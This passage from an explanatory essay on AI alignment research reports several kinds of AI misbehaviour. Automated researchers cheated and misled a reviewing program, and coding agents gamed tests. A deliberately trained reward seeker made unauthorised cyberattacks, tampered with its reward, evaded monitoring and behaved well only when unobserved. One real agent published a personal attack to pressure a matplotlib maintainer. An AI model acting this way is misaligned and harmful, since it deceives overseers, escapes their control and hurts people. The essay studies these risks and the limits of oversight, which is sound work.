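A more ambitious experiment is closer to what companies would need. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a system can help align a somewhat stronger one, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

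Chen and colleagues found that their automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these attempts resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight the automated researcher tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these 39 attempts. Chen and colleagues add that their system was not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that pursued reward more strongly might tamper with the scoring itself.

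### Agents that go too far

AI agents also cheat in ordinary work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, where Soares works, reports that they often cheat on the automated tests that check their code, sometimes after mentioning an instruction not to cheat. MIRI has long warned about AI, but Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their own study.

Such cheating can lead to other bad behavior. The Decoder's news report *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat for reward also became more deceptive and began to sabotage work. According to the headline, strict instructions not to cheat made this worse. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in models that learned to cheat on coding problems. These models became more likely to deceive people and undermine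 oversight, but showed no broad misalignment.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a more extreme case. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. But it behaved well in tests where nothing was obviously grading it, so those tests alone would have falsely reassured its developers.

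This model had the same problem as the agent that ran past the coin. The scores on these 80 tasks didn't accurately measure how well the tasks were done, and cheating earned a higher score than doing them well. Because the researchers chose flawed tasks on purpose, the result is little evidence of how often released models behave this way. It does show that strong training can aim a capable system at the wrong target.

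Anthropic (2026) also looked for harmful behaviour by agents in simulations, using models from six companies, and describes one real incident. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the change. The harm was small and a single case can't show how common such behaviour is, but it happened outside a laboratory, to someone who hadn't agreed to be part of a test.

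### When the overseer knows less than the system

In all these experiments, people could tell good behaviour from bad because they knew where the coin was, which code was insecure and which answers were false. A system more capable than its overseers could give answers they could not check. Training would then reward whatever looked right to them. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that learned to earn reward with wrong answers might become deceptive in other ways too.

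Adding more tests helps less than one might expect. Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of this would be

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

or 5%, so a rate a little below 0.3% remains quite possible. A system that handled a million tasks a day could then fail nearly 3,000 times a day. People can live with that if each failure is a wrong answer they can correct, but not if a single failure could cost them control. And the calculation assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. OpenAI relied on reading its models' written reasoning to check this, which would not work with a model that reasoned in a form people couldn't read.

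Using AI to do the checking may not solve the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could go badly wrong even if the AI doing it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Much of that research requires judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a set of experiments makes a good case that a system is safe. The AI and the people reviewing its work might all miss the same error for the same reason, which would be a common-cause failure. They might then release the next system with more confidence than they should have.

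Less capable overseers can still judge some of an AI's work by its results. A poor chess player can't evaluate a grandmaster's moves but can see who won, and doctors can test a drug on patients without understanding how an AI designed it. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising systems smarter than their supervisors "scalable oversight", and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explores whether AI systems could help solve it. Oversight is hardest when the result comes too late to be useful, as when people must decide whether to give an AI control of the economy before they can see how it would use that control.
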